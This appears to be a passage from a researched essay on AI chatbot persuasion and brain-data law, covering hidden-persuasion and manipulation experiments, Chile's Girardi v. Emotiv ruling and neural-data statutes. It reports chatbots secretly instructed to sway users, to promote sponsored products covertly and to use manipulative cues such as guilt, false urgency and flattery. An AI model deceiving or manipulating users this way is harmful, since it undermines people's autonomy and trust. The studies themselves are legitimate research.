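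The risk resembles that of a patient whose brain implant depends on its manufacturer. Losing a companion can also cause suffering. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on the shutdown of the app Soulmate, after which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Kirk and colleagues planned the end of their trial to include a chance to say goodbye, an explanation of the trial's purpose and information about relationships with AI. A company could do at least as much for people who have used its companion for years. It could also give notice of major changes, keep the old version available for a while unless it was dangerous, and let users take their chat history and the description of their character elsewhere. Another model might not sound the same, but users who could move would have less reason to put up with changes they disliked.

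## Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot

A company that can change a chatbot's personality overnight can also change which opinions it promotes. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began conspicuously inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a subtler instruction could change the minds of people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes.

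### An assistant with a secret instruction

The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot with web search and voice conversation, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For the first four weeks, the chatbot had no instructions about the policy they planned to test. They paid participants to use it for tasks such as planning trips and looking up economic data, and asked those who already used AI to bring over their preferences from their usual chatbot. Average trust in the new chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of five.

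The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. In the hidden-persuasion group, the assistant had a confidential instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, which is regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The instruction was to raise the subject only where it fitted, for example when someone asked about jobs or taxes, and to add just one or two sentences of argument. A second group had the same assistant without the instruction. The third group also had the ordinary assistant, but at the end each person had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind about basic income.

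Basic income should have been an easy subject for hidden persuasion. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it bears on many everyday questions about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it as a response to jobs lost to AI.

### One point against twenty-one

The table shows how far people moved towards the side the chatbot argued for, compared with people who heard no such arguments.

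| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to basic income, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same change in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for 1,500 dollars a month, as a yes-or-no question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The effect of hidden persuasion is so small that it is hard to distinguish from zero. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 standard deviations, and the interval for the yes-or-no question runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

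The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because participants answered the questions immediately after it, whereas most people in the hidden-persuasion group had had days or weeks to forget what the assistant told them. The effect of persuasion faded in an earlier pilot, in which Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. The assistant had a hidden instruction to stress the benefits for mental health in half the cases and to be balanced in the other half. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, but the difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after about nine. The effect of the open conversation about basic income may have faded too, but the researchers cancelled the follow-up survey that would have measured this.

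The pilot also shows that an assistant can persuade people without disclosing its aim. The effect was five times that of the eight-week campaign. The main difference was that in the pilot, the researchers had made sure people talked about the subject.

### Why so little got through

Over eight weeks, only 60 per cent of the hidden-persuasion group had at least one conversation in which basic income came up. After five weeks the figure was about a third, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

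A rough adjustment for this bottleneck divides the average effect by the share of people who could have felt it:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

The calculation assumes that the secret instruction had no effect on people with whom the assistant never discussed basic income, which is plausible because the instruction did nothing else. But the assistant sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing for its assigned side, so Velez and colleagues also counted only people who heard at least one such argument. The instruction raised their share by 51 percentage points, which gives an adjusted effect of 0.068. Both adjusted effects are less than a fifth of the 0.36 from the open conversation.

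If a passing mention had been as persuasive as the open conversation, reaching 60 per cent of people would have produced an average effect of 0.36 × 0.60, or about 0.22. The actual effect was less than a sixth of that, so low exposure explains less than half of the gap.

The mentions of basic income were weak. The sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and they were asides in a discussion of something else. Arguments against basic income often began by conceding its benefits. Fading probably also reduced the effect. Among people whose conversations had offered a chance to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was 0.099, though this comparison is exploratory because the researchers did not randomly assign who had a recent chance.

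Raising the subject more often did not make the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the subject could arise. The third of people with the most predicted openings received 1.87 persuasive arguments on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the views of the two groups shifted no differently.

A company could tell its chatbot to argue more often or more forcefully, but more users would notice. Even this restrained campaign made people slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or continue using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that effective, undetected persuasion may be hard to achieve by changing a chatbot's instructions. But their evidence that hidden persuasion would hurt a company's business is weak, because people in the hidden-persuasion group sent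 about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the assistant just as much. A company might accept slightly worse survey ratings. Velez and colleagues also note that an effect of this size could matter in a close election.

### When the user raises the subject

The bottleneck would disappear if users brought up the subject themselves. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one to keep. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people using an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent chose a sponsored book. Among those using a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2 per cent did.

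Hiding the promotion made it less effective here too. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, the share fell to 40.7 per cent, still twice the rate expected by chance. Only 14.6 per cent of these participants reported noticing any bias. Afterwards, participants could exchange their book for a dollar. Learning which books were sponsored reduced the share who kept theirs by about five percentage points, so most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it. The harm looks modest, but choosing a bad e-book also matters much less than choosing a bad loan.

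Velez and colleagues tested only one political issue, so the small effect they found may not apply to purchases or personal decisions. A woman who asks her AI companion every evening whether she should leave her husband gives it a chance to influence her each time. The participants were registered voters who had used a general assistant for a month before the persuasion began. The experiment did not include minors or people in love with a chatbot, and the assistant had no neural readings to help it decide when to try to persuade someone.

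### What Google DeepMind measured

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed the bottleneck by requiring participants to exchange at least five messages with Gemini about the assigned subject. They measured efficacy, which is how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour in the direction the model promoted. They also measured propensity, which is how often the model used any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false urgency, or making people doubt their own perception.

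The tests of behaviour involved small sums of money that participants believed were real. They could give up part of a bonus to support a campaign group, invest a bonus in the fund they had chosen, or spend one on a trial of a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented. The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. The rows on changing sides include only people who at first disagreed with the side they were about to hear.

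| Outcome | Model told to use manipulative cues | Model given only the goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

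The model changed beliefs more than behaviour. Its effect on investing was clear, but its effects on donations and supplement purchases were not statistically significant. However, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour, which is evidence that chatbots can change what people do as well as what they say they think.

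The model was most effective in finance, where being able to ask questions may have helped people understand an unfamiliar choice. If so, some of the effect came from teaching, though the teaching was one-sided. In health, among people who already preferred the promoted supplement, 50 per cent of those who talked to the model that had only a goal became much more convinced, compared with 58 per cent of those who read the cards. Participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because they looked like reviews from other users.

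Participants in India also responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit money or sign up for something, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often. A developer that tested a model only on Americans could therefore misjudge its effects elsewhere.

In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was given only the goal. The number of people who changed sides did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to persuade less, while those that disparaged a group of people, or cast doubt on sources such as the news media, tended to persuade more. These are correlations, and the model may have used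 guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. Still, training a model to stop using guilt and fear could leave it just as able to change people's minds.

Efficacy and propensity both describe what happens once a persuasive conversation begins. A developer estimating the effect on a population would also need to know how often such conversations occur. They seem to be rare in politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation.

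### Does it help to be liked?

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that intimate access is likely to make AI companions more persuasive than ordinary chatbots. The prediction is sensible, but the most closely related experiments offer little evidence that a friendly manner alone makes a chatbot more persuasive.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people to decide on a budget for flood barriers in a fictional city. Participants read the experts' recommendation and then talked to an assistant that argued against it, always with the same points. The warm version added greetings, praise and emojis. The tailored version used analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. The version with neither was the most persuasive. Warmth and tailoring each made the assistant less persuasive, and combining them made it only about as persuasive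 as the version with neither. People who trusted the assistant more were more easily persuaded, but neither feature worked by increasing trust. However, greetings, praise and emojis from an unfamiliar assistant are not much like friendship.

An AI may not need to do much to gain people's trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss science, logic and probability questions with an AI adviser over five conversations. In one experiment, the adviser argued for the right answer in the first four conversations with some students and for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that students were, on average, 95 per cent sure of.

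| How often the adviser changed the student's answer | Right four times before | Wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see it | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row is not statistically significant, so without feedback, a bad record did not detectably reduce students' reliance on the adviser. Across the experiments, students tended to rely on it heavily from the start and to lose trust only when they saw evidence of its mistakes. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success.

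Users of AI companions rarely get feedback like this. If a companion advises someone to stop speaking to his brother, nobody shows him the correct answer afterwards. Attachment may therefore help more to keep trust than to win it, if users who love a companion excuse its bad advice. This is a guess that these experiments could not test, because the students had no relationship with the adviser.

Attachment to a chatbot could also give it more opportunities to influence someone. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked a language model for advice on five consecutive days, and found that personalised models changed how people sought advice and shared information. Someone who confides in a chatbot gives it more subjects on which to influence her, even if each argument is no more persuasive than a stranger's.

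In the eight-week experiment, people who had trusted the assistant beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, but the difference could easily be due to chance. No published experiment seems to have varied attachment and then measured persuasion. The steering method from the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues would make such an experiment possible. Researchers could give some people a warm version of a chatbot and others a distant one for a month, then have both versions make the same argument about something the participants cared about. Comparing people who are already attached with people who aren't would be less informative, because those who grow fond of chatbots may be easier to persuade for other reasons.

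### Warnings before the conversation

Susser and colleagues believe that people can adjust for an influence they know about. If so, a warning should weaken it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before some of the conversations, participants read that language models can have motives other than accuracy, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively. The AI then tried to change participants' views on housing or another political issue.

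Without the warning, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points out of 100 toward the AI's position. The warning reduced this shift by about 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60). In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the AI would argue for had no clear additional effect. Trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly.

This is an impressive result for a few sentences of text, but warnings have done much less in other settings.

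| What people were doing | What they learned | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing politics (Orchinik and Rand) | AI may be trying to persuade | Cut by about half |
| Choosing an e-book (Salvi and colleagues) | The chatbot promotes some books, which carry a "Sponsored" label | Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, not significant |

Labels that only identify a message as AI-generated do not seem to help either, according to *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Readers learn from such a label that an AI wrote the message, but they get no reason to think the AI is misleading them.

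Warnings also failed with writing assistants. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* describes experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which people wrote about social issues with autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. The writers' opinions moved towards that side, and telling them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. The study's abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, adds that the assistant influenced people more than similar suggestions shown as ordinary text.

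*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People writing with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from the ideas the assistant presented. A warning can make someone reject a bad suggestion, but it doesn't reveal the good ones the assistant left out. The same may be true of shoppers, who can distrust a sponsored book without knowing which unsponsored one they would have preferred. But in a political argument, people start with their own opinion, and a warning gives them a reason to keep it.

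### Better thinking or just more resistance?

A warning that halves persuasion does not necessarily restore deliberation. Someone who reads it might examine the AI's claims more carefully, or she might discount everything the AI tells her. Discounting everything protects her from manipulation, but it also stops her from learning anything from the AI.

Some evidence points towards discounting. In the experiment behind *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against misconceptions about economics, defending the view most academic economists hold, and was instructed not to invent evidence. Suspicion of political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive, so that suspicion also protected people's misconceptions. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI* compares people who thought they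 were talking to an AI with people who thought they were talking to a human. Those who saw the AI label found the conversation less neutral and more threatening to their freedom, but the two groups did not clearly differ in how much they argued back in their minds.

Orchinik and Rand recognise the problem and want future warnings to make people more discerning instead of generally sceptical. It is unclear from their data which of these their warning did. Its effect did not vary significantly between factual and emotional appeals or across 15 political topics, but the individual comparisons were too imprecise to rule out moderate differences. A more direct test would vary the quality of the arguments. If warnings restore deliberation, they should weaken misleading arguments much more than sound ones. If they weaken both equally, they only make people more sceptical in general.

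Even a warning that acts as a shield may be useful when the chatbot's owner is hiding its aims. But a company that secretly instructs its assistant to promote a policy will not warn its users, and users may soon stop noticing a general warning that they see every day. The September experiments tested only a fresh warning before a single conversation. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits as another safeguard, because hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in what the chatbot writes. An auditor could send the same questions about jobs and taxes every week and check whether the answers had started to mention basic income. This would work less well for a companion that adapts to one person's history, since an auditor with a new account would not see the conversations where the persuasion happened.

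## Chile's ruling on brain data and the laws that followed

Most laws written specifically to protect the mind regulate the recordings that companies keep, rather than the influence an auditor looks for in a chatbot's answers. The best-known case under such a law began when Guido Girardi, a Chilean doctor and former senator, bought a brain-sensing headset and took its maker to court.

### A headset and its terms of use

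The headset was the Insight, a wireless EEG band that the San Francisco company Emotiv sells online. Girardi received his on 21 March 2022. He accepted Emotiv's terms when he opened an account in its cloud and again when he installed its software, according to the judgment of the Supreme Court of Chile (2023). He recorded his brain activity under the free licence but could not export the recordings without paying for a "PRO" licence. Emotiv stored the recordings in its cloud and kept brain data for "scientific and historical research" even after users closed their accounts. Open Forum's *Your brain for sale* describes the terms as a worldwide, irrevocable and perpetual licence over the user's brain data.

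Girardi was one of the senators who had proposed the paragraph that Chile added to Article 19 of its constitution in October 2021. The paragraph requires scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and psychological integrity, and it requires legislators to protect "brain activity" and the information that comes from it.

He asked the courts to make Emotiv delete his data, rewrite its privacy policy for Chilean users and stop selling the Insight in Chile until it had done so. He listed the risks of leaving brain recordings with a company, such as hacking, resale and reuse for purposes he had not approved. Emotiv replied that he had expressly consented, that these risks were hypothetical, and that he could have withdrawn his consent at any time but never did. It also said that it anonymised the data it used for research, and that the resulting statistics fell outside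 Chile's privacy law.

The Court of Appeals in Santiago sided with Emotiv in May 2023. Pino Pino (2025), in *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre “neuroderechos”*, explains that the judges treated the case largely as a dispute between a buyer and a seller, and found no concrete harm to the buyer. They still ordered Emotiv to delete the buyer's data within 15 days, because the company had said it was willing to.

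### What the Supreme Court relied on

The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 9 August 2023. Its reasoning had four main steps:

1. The 2021 amendment is a "direct mandate of protection", and several international texts also connect science with human rights.
2. Chilean law on research with human subjects requires prior, express and informed consent. A customer who accepts the terms of a product has not given it. Researchers need specific consent that states the purpose of the research, and a company cannot avoid asking by anonymising the data.
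3. The state should examine a new technology that reaches brain activity before anyone sells it in the country.
4. Emotiv sold the Insight without all the relevant authorisations and before the health authority had evaluated it, and so violated Girardi's rights to physical and psychological integrity and to privacy.

The court ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from Girardi's use of the device, and told the health and customs authorities to examine the product. It did not order the company to stop selling the Insight or rewrite its policy. Girardi's lawyer said the ruling would not be a total ban on Emotiv doing business in Chile, according to BusinessLIVE's *Hands off my brainwaves* (2023). Girardi had also invoked freedom of conscience and the right to property, but the judges did not find a violation of either, so the absolute protection of freedom of thought played no part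 in the result.

The second step is the most convincing. Someone who buys a headset to see how well she concentrates has not volunteered for a study of something else. Emotiv let users opt out of sharing their data for research, but the court required the company to ask first. Asking first matters because a company can delete a person's recordings only while it can still tell which ones are hers. If Emotiv had fully anonymised some of Girardi's recordings, it could no longer have found them to delete. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, think Emotiv only pseudonymised the data, which means it stored names separately from the recordings but someone could later reconnect them.

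The last two steps are weaker. Chile's health authority had already told the lower court that the Insight needed no authorisation, and the only missing document the judgment identifies is a customs certificate. According to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, the authority concluded in 2024 that the Insight was not a medical device because Emotiv did not sell it for diagnosis or treatment. The Supreme Court had called for a review that no agency clearly had the power to carry out. This should trouble anyone who values the freedom to use neurotechnology, because if companies had to wait for a review that nobody conducts, no adult in Chile could buy such a headset, even after careful thought.

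A bill that would set detailed rules has passed Chile's Senate. In April 2026 it was before a committee of the Chamber of Deputies, which scheduled a session with experts including Rafael Yuste.

### Did Girardi need a new right?

Yuste told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the ruling was "a real foot in the door for future brain jurisprudence". Pino Pino argues that the judges decided a dispute about personal data rather than neurorights, and that they mentioned the amendment without interpreting it. He also points out that the deletion order gave Girardi something Emotiv had already offered.

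The deletion order could stand without the amendment. A 2006 law already covered research consent, and the constitution already protected privacy, psychological integrity and, since 2018, personal data. The demand for state review before sale would be harder to justify without the amendment, because it depends on the idea that brain activity needs special care. The amendment therefore seems to have mattered most to this demand, which the health authority later found it had no ordinary power to apply.

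Girardi's complaint also fit the proposed right to mental privacy much better than the one to mental integrity. The headset recorded his brain activity without changing it, and he showed no harm, so his case would have failed Ienca and Andorno's 2017 test for a violation of mental integrity. The court found a violation of psychological integrity anyway, without explaining how storing the recordings had affected his mind.

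Supporters of new rights, including Yuste, Ienca and Andorno, can answer that with a right written for brain data, people can act before they suffer harm and judges need not stretch laws made for other things. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues add that data protection law covers only information about an identifiable person, and that neither Chile's law nor the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists brain data as sensitive. Brain recordings can also reveal more as decoding improves, so users cannot know what they are handing over. But Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues accept that the court could have treated brain data as sensitive under the existing law, much as European lawyers did with genetic data before legislation listed it.

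Christoph Bublitz, who developed cognitive liberty as a legal right, has criticized proposals for new neurorights. In a 2022 article cited by Pino Pino, he argued that the proposed list would inflate the catalogue of human rights and treat the brain as more exceptional than it is. He would rather clarify existing rights, such as freedom of thought. In a panel discussion described in Digital Watch's *Neurotechnology and privacy*, the legal researcher Petra Zandonella similarly argued that privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights is already broad enough, and that a separate right to mental privacy could create legal uncertainty. Damian Eke, another panelist, worried that questionable research would move to countries with weaker oversight, particularly since the GDPR does not explicitly mention neural data.

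Horiuchi suggests comparing the duties each law creates. If existing law gives people notice, access to their data, an effective way to challenge a decision and an independent audit, a new rule need not repeat them. By that standard, Chile needed an agency clearly responsible for consumer headsets more than it needed a new right. It had amended its constitution two years before the ruling and still had no such agency.

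Under a third approach, suggested by Girardi's unsuccessful property claim, people would own their brain data. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) warns that this could make it normal to demand the data in exchange for a job, insurance or a service. Someone who badly needs work may have little choice but to sell. But a ban on selling would also prevent well-informed adults from being paid for recordings they are happy to share. Rules against making a job depend on the sale would address that pressure while still letting these adults sell their data.

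### Four definitions of neural data

American states have mostly protected neural data by adding it to existing privacy laws. Colorado was the first, in 2024, and California followed (Browning, 2025, *On the Same Wavelength*). Montana's law took effect in October 2025 and Connecticut's in July 2026.

The definitions differ in which parts of the nervous system they cover. The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body.

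| State | Signals covered | Information inferred from other data | Another limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Central and peripheral, if a device can process them | Not neural data, because the definition requires a measurement of the nervous system | Only data used, or intended for use, to identify someone |
| California | Central and peripheral | Expressly excluded | Consumers can limit some uses, but companies need not ask first |
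| Montana | Central and peripheral | Excludes physical effects of neural activity, such as pupil dilation and breathing rate | Part of a genetic privacy law that applies to fewer companies |
| Connecticut | Central only | No express exclusion, but the definition requires a measurement of the nervous system | None of the above |

An EEG headset produces neural data under all four definitions, provided Colorado's extra condition is met. Wristbands are harder to classify. Meta's wristband detects the electrical activity of muscles. Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) describes how early users write messages with a finger on any surface while the band detects the intended movement before it is visible. Connecticut's definition excludes these signals because they come from outside the brain and spinal cord, but California's probably includes them. In Montana,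 a company could argue that the band measures muscle activity, which is a physical effect of neural activity and therefore excluded.

Colorado's identification condition could exclude much more. Emotiv's *A Collaborative Approach to Neurotech Regulation* praises the state's law and describes it as covering neural data "collected to determine a person's identity". On that reading, the law would probably not have covered Girardi's recordings, since Emotiv did not need his brain waves to know who he was. It also would not cover a headset that estimated a customer's mood to sell her something, if the company identified her by her account.

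Legislators elsewhere have not agreed on a standard definition. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) found none in the bills that states were considering early in the year. By August, companies, lawmakers and unions in California were contesting rules for brain data at work, according to Johnson's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026).

The federal MIND Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) arrange a report on what further powers it needs, which gaps existing laws leave and how companies should protect neural data, according to CSIS's *When Thought Becomes Data*. The bill would not settle those questions itself, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027. Antonopoulos wrote in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* in November 2026 that federal protection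 depends on general rules, such as the FTC's power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

The American privacy scholar Daniel Solove thinks that including peripheral nerves in every neural data law would fix only part of the problem. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) considers these laws necessary but far from sufficient, because companies can learn so much about mental activity from other data. He thinks protecting the mind requires a radical change in how the law regulates personal data in general.

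### The same score from brain signals and from writing

Horiuchi makes a similar point by comparing two cases in which an employer receives a score that classifies a job applicant as emotionally unstable. Software calculated the score from brain signals that a wearable device recorded in one case, and from the applicant's writing and old online posts in the other. The score's format, its range of accuracy, the hiring decision, and how long the employer keeps the score are the same in both cases.

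| Rule | Score from brain signals | Score from writing |
|---|---|---|
| California's neural data law | The recording is sensitive; the score may be | Not covered by the neural definition |
| Chile's constitution | Explicit protection for information from brain activity | No explicit protection |
| GDPR | Personal data, and stricter rules may apply | Personal data, and stricter rules may apply |
| Horiuchi's proposal | Strictest level for permitted uses | Strictest level for permitted uses |

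The applicant loses the job in either case, but a law that covers only neural data gives the employer a reason to switch to the written version, which has fewer rules. General privacy and employment law might still restrict that version.

Scores from writing can be poor evidence. Horiuchi cites a study by Peters and Matz in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's personality traits from up to 200 of their Facebook posts. The average correlation with what people reported about themselves was 0.29. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the chance that an estimate puts someone on the same side of the average as her own report is:

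½ + arcsin(0.29) ÷ π ≈ 0.59

Random guessing would get this right half the time. An employer who rejected everyone with an above-average instability score would be wrong about roughly four in ten of them, judging by how they describe themselves.

Better software would reduce those errors, but its accurate estimates could expose a secret or show a company whom it can pressure. Horiuchi calls this harm from success and distinguishes it from harm from error, as when an employer rejects a calm applicant because of a wrong estimate. He wants separate safeguards for each because validation helps with harm from error but may worsen harm from success.

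His rules would apply to any technology, whatever data it uses, if it meets three conditions:

- it produces or shapes a score, label, alert or other representation;
- someone presents or uses that representation as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, intends or decides;
- the representation can reasonably be linked to an identifiable person.

The rules would not cover a heart-rate reading until software turned it into an estimate of anxiety. They would not cover a spelling assistant unless it built a profile of the writer's depression or personality. Horiuchi also excludes human judgement, so the rules would not apply to a manager who reads a letter and thinks its writer sounds nervous.

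The employer in both of his cases would have to show that the score was valid for hiring, submit it to independent review, tell the applicant how it affected the decision, and give her a way to challenge it. A human reviewer would need authority to disregard the score. If the device required surgery, its makers would also have duties concerning bodily safety and removal. A stricter rule, the presumptive ban on non-consensual closed loops, would apply to some interventions.

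The main risk is that regulation makes weak science look respectable. A company could advertise that its instability score complied with the law on mental-state inference, and employers might take this as proof that the score worked. Horiuchi replies that a score can fall under the rules without being valid or admissible. He is right legally, but employers would notice the difference only if regulators publicly rejected bad scores. His scheme also relies on terms such as "substantial disadvantage", and he accepts that its thresholds are provisional and untested.

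### Regulating uses instead of sources

José M. Muñoz, who contributed to a legal brief on Girardi's side, favours rules based on how brain data are used. In *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (The Transmitter, 2026), he argues that such rules would protect the people whose data are involved without freezing basic research. He is also concerned about research institutions that have to collect and share data under definitions that vary from state to state.

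A university and a trucking company might both hold EEG recordings of tired people. A rule based on the data's source would treat the recordings alike. A rule based on use could let the university reanalyse its recordings to study sleep, with ethical approval, and forbid the company from using its recordings to dismiss drivers. The ban could also cover dismissals based on tiredness estimated from a camera or from steering.

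The Chilean judgment partly supports this approach. The judges objected to Emotiv claiming Girardi's recordings of his brain activity for research without asking him again, because the change of use required new consent. They did not object to his making the recordings for his own purposes.

Still, rules on use apply late in the process. A regulator may never learn that a company used a hidden score, and a ban on misuse does not help after someone has stolen the recordings. Horiuchi calls regulating use alone the most serious alternative to his proposal, and he would adopt it wherever lawmakers can define the harmful act directly. He keeps the earlier duties in his proposal because a score can pass between companies before anyone makes a decision with it. By then, the final user may not know how it was produced or whether the person cooperated.

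### The case for a special rule on brain recordings

The applicant is equally badly off in both of Horiuchi's cases only because Horiuchi made everything else the same. In practice, brain signals could merit special status because people can choose their words and delete their posts but cannot edit a brain signal as a device records it. An implant can also be difficult to remove, and a patient who relies on one to speak cannot easily refuse to be recorded.

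A brain recording can also become more revealing after someone has consented to it. Kunz and colleagues decoded a participant's free thinking from stored data, and a future decoder might recover more from the same file. New software can also extract more from old messages, but the people who wrote them knew what the words meant.

A law limited to neural data is also easier to enforce, because it is much easier for an inspector to establish that a product contains electrodes than to prove that a company treats typing speed as evidence of sadness. A law that classed every clue to a person's mind as sensitive might cover most of what people write and do online. Companies would then ask for consent so often that users would stop reading the requests.

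These reasons support strict rules for collecting and keeping brain recordings, but they don't justify letting employers make the same decision from a chat log. A legislature could require specific permission for neural recording and regulate important decisions based on any inference about a person's mind. A UK citizens' jury of 20 people reached a compatible view in 2026. It opposed a ban on neurotechnology, which could hinder medicine, but rejected the use of brain data for targeted advertising or behavioural manipulation, according to MLex's *Don't ban neurotech, ensure strong regulation of brain data, watchdog report says* (2026).

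### What 194 countries agreed

The broadest international text is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's 194 member states adopted on 11 November 2025. It is not binding, but member states are supposed to turn it into their own laws and policies.

It goes further than the American statutes on inference. Paragraph 17 applies the same ethical principles to neural data and to other data from which mental states can be inferred, such as eye movements and heart rate. It would cover both of Horiuchi's scores. Under paragraphs 85 and 86, states should consider treating all such data as sensitive. Those paragraphs also address companies that make a service conditional on the data, or use the data for targeted advertising without prior, free and informed consent. Paragraph 83 recommends stricter rules for greater risks but leaves governments to define the risk levels.

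The provisions on influence are less definite. A summary by UNESCO's Canadian, German and UK national commissions lists them by paragraph:

| Subject | What states should do |
|---|---|
| Manipulation (132, 138) | Ensure that neurotechnology does not lead to it, especially where devices exploit the brain's dopamine reward system |
| Nudging, recommender systems, marketing during sleep and closed-loop environments (140) | Address the ethical and human rights questions they raise |
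| Compulsive use by children (138, 145) | Regulate games and recreational platforms to prevent it |
| Dependency and loss of skills in education (122) | Set up oversight |
| Work (124) | Keep neurotechnology voluntary, and let workers opt out at any time |

A government could follow the Recommendation's paragraph on nudging by commissioning a study, whereas the paragraph on work describes a rule that a court could apply. The provisions on manipulation and dependency also mainly concern neurotechnology. The Recommendation may cover an AI companion without sensors when it estimates that a user is lonely, but it is much less clear that it covers how the companion then persuades her to stay.

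In October 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a paper on governing neurodata. LaCasse, in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, reports that it recommends ways to protect brain data and use them securely in research and business. A month earlier, in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, had argued that governments must look beyond data to whole systems of devices, models, cloud services and business practices that could estimate someone's mental state, adapt to it and influence them in a continuous loop. The group accepts that many of these capabilities are still unevenly developed, and wants regulation in proportion to both present abilities and plausible future ones.

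### Influence that needs no protected data

Data rules can prevent some influence. If an app may not read Maya's EEG headset, it cannot use the recording to ask her to stay when she seems tired. Requiring specific consent would also stop a company from secretly giving a chatbot people's heart rates to help it argue, as Wei and colleagues did in their experiment. But people who agree to such sensing may still be unable to tell how it shapes the chatbot's replies.

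Other kinds of influence need hardly any personal data. The companion app that answered a goodbye with "I want to say one more thing" only had to recognise the goodbye. It did not estimate anyone's mood, so even Horiuchi's broad definition of mental-state inference would not cover it. The chatbot that steered readers towards sponsored e-books needed information about which books the seller wanted to promote, not about how customers felt. Similarly, a law on neural data can protect the readings from a patient's brain implant, but it does not limit the current that the implant delivers.

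Deletion is also a poor remedy for influence. If Emotiv erased Girardi's recordings, he would be in much the same position as before he bought the headset. But if a companion app had spent a year persuading him to distrust his brother, erasing the chat log would not restore his trust, and it would destroy the evidence of the persuasion.

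## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

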